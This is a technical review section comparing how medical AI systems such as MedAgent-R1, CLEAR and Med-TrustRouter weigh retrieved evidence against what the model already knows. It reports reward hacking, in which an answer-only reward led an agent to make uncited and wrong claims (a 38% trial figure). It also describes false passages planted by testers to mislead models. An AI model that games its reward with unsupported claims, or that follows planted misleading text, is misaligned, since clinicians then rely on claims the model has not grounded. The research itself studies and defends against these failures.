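Outsiders have difficulty establishing even basic facts about Open Evidence. Mayo Clinic's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?* says the extent of the content it searches is unclear. Accounts require a National Provider Identifier, the number that US clinicians use for billing. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who can't assess the service's sources or the precision of its search because she has no such number.

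A separate review, also titled *OpenEvidence*, cites the company's co-founder, Daniel Nadler, as saying that the model learned only from material the company may legally use, such as US government publications and licensed journals. If he is right, the model may have learned from some of the same articles it now retrieves, which would make accidental agreement between its answers and those articles especially likely.

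Some tests need only the finished answer, but most tests of evidence use require control over the documents.

| Question | What the tester needs | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited article support the statement? | The answer and the article | Yes |
| Does the answer stay the same when the question is repeated? | An account | Yes |
| Would the model answer the same way without documents? | A way to turn off the search | No |
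| Does the answer change if a passage's result is reversed? | A way to edit the passage | No |
| Did the search miss the right article, or did the model overlook it? | A list of everything the search returned | No |

For the miscarriage answer, the search may have returned only research that did not apply, or it may also have found a suitable study that the model did not use. A tester with access to the system could remove the inapplicable research and ask again. If the answer stayed the same, that research had probably not caused the error. The excessive dose could have come from a misread passage, an incorrect source or the model's parametric knowledge, and each cause would need a different fix.

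OpenEvidence's *Your API to Medical AI* offered business customers API access, priced per answer. Such access would make it easier to ask thousands of questions and count errors, but a tester would still need to control which documents reached the model. Pasting an altered abstract into the question would not replace that control, because a system may treat text from a user differently from text that its own search returned.

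Outsiders can still learn something by asking the same questions before and after a medical society revises a guideline and checking whether the answers change to match. The company might update its model in the same week, so they would also need to track questions on subjects where the guidance had not changed. If an answer correctly reports figures from a trial published after the model's training ended, those figures must have come from retrieved text. This second test works only for new findings and requires knowing when training ended.

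CORA is much easier to examine. Chanda and colleagues released its code, questions and the physicians' responses, and anyone can download Llama 4 Scout. With copies of the guidelines and textbook, another team could take the 11 wrong answers that had a supportive citation, remove the cited passages and run the questions again. If CORA's answers changed, the passages that convinced the physicians probably also misled the model.

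## Training and routing models to depend on evidence selectively

If removing the cited passages changed CORA's wrong answers, its developers would want the model to rely less on those passages but no less on sound ones. They could train the model to base its answers on what it retrieves, or leave the model unchanged and add a procedure for deciding when retrieved text may change an answer.

### Why a reward for right answers can teach a shortcut

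Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) took the first approach in *MedAgent-R1*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, can search guidelines, drug and disease databases, and PubMed up to eight times per question. It then summarizes the evidence and gives its answer. It is supposed to cite a numbered search result for every claim in the summary.

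The agent first learned to imitate 38,000 example runs with correct answers and mostly supported claims. The agent at this stage is the supervised baseline. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 other questions.

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer from parametric knowledge therefore earns the same reward as one based on the search results. Models can often answer exam questions without using the results because their parametric knowledge already includes many of the answers. Training with this outcome-only reward raised average accuracy on four medical question sets from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims not supported by a cited result rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

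In one example, the patient was a man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a previous heart attack. The outcome-only model ran one guideline search and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then added, without a citation, that drugs in empagliflozin's class had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The reward could not penalise this error because it depended only on the final answer, which was correct.

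### A reward that checks the citations

Chen and colleagues therefore made the credit for a right answer conditional on support for the claims. Their reward is

*R* = *g* × *r*_acc + 0.2 × *r*_valid + 0.5 × *r*_faith + 0.1 × *r*_concise

- ***r*_acc** is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- ***r*_faith** measures support. A classifier estimates the probability that a cited result implies the claim, and the claim receives the highest probability among its citations. If every claim scores above 0.7, *r*_faith is the average. Otherwise it is −0.5.
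- ***g*** is the gate. It is 1 if *r*_faith is positive and 0 if not.
- ***r*_valid** is the share of searches that return text similar enough to the query.
- ***r*_concise** is minus the number of searches divided by eight. It discourages the agent from collecting many results in the hope that one will fit.

Suppose three attempts each run four searches, all with relevant results.

| Attempt | *r*_acc | *r*_faith | *g* | Reward |
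|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all claims supported | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Wrong answer, all claims supported | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 |

A wrong answer with supported claims receives a higher reward than a right answer with one unsupported claim. This removes the incentive to reach the right answer through unsupported claims, but a claim copied from a false article also counts as supported.

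With the full reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. With only the gate removed, 12.8% of claims were unsupported. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 15.2% of claims unsupported for the supervised baseline, 30.5% with the outcome-only reward and 4.3% with the full reward.

These figures measure citation support, so they don't rule out post-rationalisation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot enforce a causal link between the evidence and the decision.

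### Replacing the retrieved text

To test for that link, they changed the search results and measured accuracy on 800 questions. In one condition, the agent received results for a different, randomly chosen question as a placebo. In the other, it received only a notice that the search had found no relevant information.

| Model | Normal results (%) | Irrelevant results (%) | Results removed (%) | Loss with irrelevant results (points) |
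|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 69.64 | 61.25 | 57.88 | 8.39 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.56 | 69.38 | 67.75 | 5.18 |
| Full reward | 75.12 | 58.50 | 54.63 | 16.62 |

The losses are approximate because the scores in the "normal" column match the averages over the four complete question sets, not a score on these 800 questions. The comparison between models is more reliable. With irrelevant results, the full model answered 87 fewer of the 800 questions correctly than the outcome-only model, although the two were almost equally accurate in ordinary use. This is good evidence that the full reward made the model depend more on what it retrieved.

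The full model's loss does not show good judgement. Both models started from the same baseline, so the full model probably has much of the knowledge that the outcome-only model used to answer those 87 questions. A model with good judgement would identify the text as being about something else and use that knowledge, or report that the evidence was insufficient. The prompt asks for such a report, and some of the loss may come from answers that reported insufficient evidence but did not earn a mark.

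Irrelevant text could mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. If misleading were the larger problem, irrelevant results should have hurt more than no results, but all three models did worse with no results than with irrelevant ones. This could also be because the notice made the models more hesitant, or because text about another medical question sometimes helped by chance. Counting how often each condition changed a right answer to a specific wrong one would help separate these effects.

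The test also did not include text that argued for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning does not always protect models against such text, since the search agents in *RAG-Stress* had high misleading rates. At least one of them, Search-R1, was trained with a reward for correct answers, so this reward does not always teach a model to ignore documents.

### Comparing separate answers

The system in *CLEAR* needs no further training. It answers each question three times, once from parametric knowledge, once with 16 snippets from a fixed local collection, and once with eight documents from a web search. The model then grades the web documents as high, medium or low quality and compares the three answers and their evidence.

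The rules require the most caution when the first two answers agree and the web answer differs, for example when the first two recommend norepinephrine for septic shock and the web answer recommends dopamine.

If the comparison favours dopamine, the system checks for at least one high-quality web document. If there is none, it keeps norepinephrine. Otherwise, it switches to dopamine only if a follow-up search directly supports dopamine, shows that norepinephrine is not better supported, and leaves no serious conflict. The developers call this the override guard. If the comparison favours norepinephrine, a "challenge audit" can still reopen the question, but only with one high-quality or two medium-quality documents and clear support from a follow-up search.

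The table compares CLEAR's accuracy with that of the same models without documents. NEJM-QA contains questions from specialist board examinations.

| Questions | o3-mini alone (%) | o3-mini with CLEAR (%) | Qwen-3.5-9B alone (%) | Qwen-3.5-9B with CLEAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.4 | 92.7 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| NEJM-QA | 84.1 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| PubMedQA | 79.4 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 |

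For o3-mini, the gains amount to only four questions on MedQA and six on NEJM-QA. Its scores on these sets fell to 87.8% and 78.3% when it was given the web evidence without the other two answers, which is a more informative result. Comparing the sources therefore prevented most of the drop that web evidence caused by itself.

Qwen's larger gains may partly come from GPT-4o, which ran the web searches. On 126 internal medicine questions, CLEAR got 14 more right than Qwen alone when it used GPT-4o's search, but only five more when it used a different search service.

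On MedRBench, a set of patient cases, CLEAR raised o3-mini's score from 71.3 to 82.4. However, the search found the published report that the case was based on for 60% of the diagnosis questions and 75% of the treatment questions. On HealthBench, which scores answers in realistic health conversations, o3-mini's score fell from 0.333 to 0.242 with CLEAR. The developers attribute the drop to the added evidence interfering with answers that were already strong.

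With Qwen, the system ran 123 follow-up searches on the three multiple-choice sets and accepted a revised answer after 12 of them. With these searches turned off, it got 22 fewer answers right, so the accepted revisions can explain at most 12 of the 22. The rest of the difference may have come from searches that blocked a bad revision, or from variation between runs.

The developers publish no figures for cost or speed, but the procedure needs at least five model calls per question: three to answer, one to grade the web documents and one to compare the answers. The developers did not plant false documents, so the results don't show how well the two checks would guard against a convincing one.

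### Screening evidence before it changes an answer

Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, planted false material. They used a language model to write passages and lines of reasoning that supported wrong answers to exam questions, for example by citing an outdated guideline or reversing a drug warning. Their system, Med-TrustRouter, is meant to prevent regressions, which are right answers that become wrong after the model reads outside material.

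The system prepares five candidate answers:

- a direct answer from parametric knowledge
- an answer that uses the retrieved passage
- an answer that reviews a supplied line of reasoning
- an answer from a second model that checks the direct one
- an answer that reconciles the passage with what the first model recalls

A separate judge model rates whether the passage is trustworthy. A small statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, then estimates each candidate's chance of being right from the judge's ratings, the agreement between candidates and similar signals. It makes 30 estimates per candidate, each from a different resample of the training data. The score is

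score = (candidate's average estimate − direct answer's average estimate) − 0.25 × spread of the candidate's estimates

The direct answer stands unless another candidate scores at least 0.02 higher and its spread is no more than 0.30. (A third condition, a minimum score of −0.05, rarely matters.)

Suppose the direct answer is norepinephrine, with an average estimate of 0.60 and a spread of 0.04, which give it a score of −0.01. The passage recommends dopamine, and the answer based on it has an average of 0.62 and a spread of 0.08, which give it a score of 0. That is only 0.01 higher, so norepinephrine remains the answer. If dopamine's average were 0.70 instead, it would score 0.08 and replace norepinephrine.

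If the judge marks the passage as trustworthy, the system skips this comparison with the direct answer and chooses between the two candidates that rely most directly on outside material.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in seven settings, four with false material and three with ordinary questions. The table gives accuracy in four of the settings and the average for all seven.

| Setting | Direct answer (%) | Always use the passage (%) | Med-TrustRouter (%) |
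|---|---|---|---|
| False passages | 86.4 | 54.7 | 88.1 |
| False passages, harder questions | 72.9 | 34.1 | 68.2 |
| MedQA | 85.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| PubMedQA | 48.1 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| **Average of all seven** | **75.0** | **56.4** | **78.9** |

In the four settings with false material, the router changed 75 of 1,422 correct direct answers to wrong ones (5.3%) and corrected 93 of 243 wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the default as preventing regression by construction, but it only limited regression in these settings. On the harder questions with false passages, the router made eight correct answers wrong and corrected four wrong ones, so the model would have answered more questions correctly if it had ignored the passages.

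The router gained an average of nearly four points over direct answers, and about 3.2 of those points came from PubMedQA. The judge trusted the useful passage on almost every PubMedQA question and rarely trusted a false one. But the useful passages were real research abstracts, while a language model had written the false ones, so the judge may have relied partly on style. Its instructions also warned against rejecting a real abstract just because its result was narrow or surprising. A retracted study or a falsified abstract would probably be harder to detect.

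The procedure averages 5.81 model calls per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.94 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.87 for direct answers. A hospital would also need questions with known answers to train the router.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

A method that requires less computation lets the model answer first and searches only if the model seems uncertain. The system subtracts the probability of the model's second choice from that of its first. If this margin reaches a threshold, the system keeps the answer after one model call. Otherwise, it retrieves five documents and the model answers again.

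The method assumes that wrong answers usually have small margins. She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, using Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three sets. The last column of the table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has a larger margin than a wrong one (0.5 means no better than guessing).

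| Questions | No documents (%) | Always retrieve (%) | AUC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2 | 74.6 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8 | 79.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8 | 26.0 | 0.506 |

The margin was informative on the two easier sets, where retrieval made little difference, but useless on MedXpertQA, where retrieval helped most. Statistical corrections raised its AUC there to 0.507 at best. In a test on 200 MedXpertQA questions, four other signals, including the model's rating of its own certainty and the consistency of its answers over five attempts, also had AUCs of about 0.5 or lower. The model often repeated the same wrong answer.

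A system that retrieves evidence only when the margin between its top two answers is below a threshold can leave confident errors uncorrected. Suppose a model wrongly favors dopamine, giving it a probability of 0.85 and norepinephrine 0.10. The margin of 0.75 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the system doesn't retrieve the passage that could have corrected the answer. A threshold of 1, which was the best setting on MedXpertQA, would trigger retrieval here, but it would also do so for nearly every other question.

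Even a perfect signal of which answers were already right would have added little accuracy there. According to the published counts, retrieval corrected 66 answers and made 13 correct ones wrong. The signal would have preserved those 13, a gain of 2.6 points over always retrieving. (The two counts imply a net gain from retrieval of 10.6 points, slightly less than the 11.2 in the table.) Selective retrieval on such hard questions could therefore avoid some searches but hardly improve the answers.

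The researchers also tested five larger models, using each model's stated certainty as the measure of confidence. Four had a lower AUC on MedXpertQA than on MedQA, but two were already close to chance on MedQA. Because She and colleagues did not report how much retrieval helped these models, the test confirms that confidence can be unreliable but not that it fails where retrieval is most useful.

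One recommendation is to always retrieve when nobody has tested the confidence signal on the relevant kind of question. This is reasonable if the documents are mostly sound, but not if many resemble the false passages used to test Med-TrustRouter.

### The same two conflicts under each method

The table applies the four methods to septic shock. In the first case, the model's answer without retrieval is norepinephrine, and the search returns a false passage that recommends dopamine. In the second, the model's answer without retrieval is dopamine, and the search returns a sound passage that recommends norepinephrine. The entries are predictions based on each method's design, because no study tested all four on the same questions.

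| Method | Right prior, bad evidence | Wrong prior, good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgent-R1 | Probably follows the false passage, because its reward checks support but not truth | Probably corrects the answer |
| CLEAR | Keeps norepinephrine if the local collection agrees and the false web document fails the checks | Corrects the answer if the sound document passes the checks or the local collection also supports it |
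| Med-TrustRouter | Usually keeps norepinephrine, unless the judge trusts the passage | Usually corrects the answer if the judge trusts the passage, but may keep the error if it doesn't |
| Search only when unsure | Keeps norepinephrine if confident, because it never retrieves the passage; may switch if unsure | Keeps dopamine if confident; can correct it if unsure |

A newly revised guideline is a harder version of the second case, because the old advice may be in both the model's training data and the local collection. CLEAR would then treat their agreement as the default, which the new guideline would have to override. Med-TrustRouter's judge might rate the guideline as unreliable because it contradicts what the judge learned in training. A system that searches only when its confidence is low might never retrieve the new guideline.

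Of the four, MedAgent-R1 would most readily follow the new guideline if its search found it. It scored 73% on 100 new questions about guideline updates from 2025, but Chen and colleagues report no score without documents for comparison. It would also be the most likely of the four to be misled if the search returned the old edition, because it follows retrieved text so readily.
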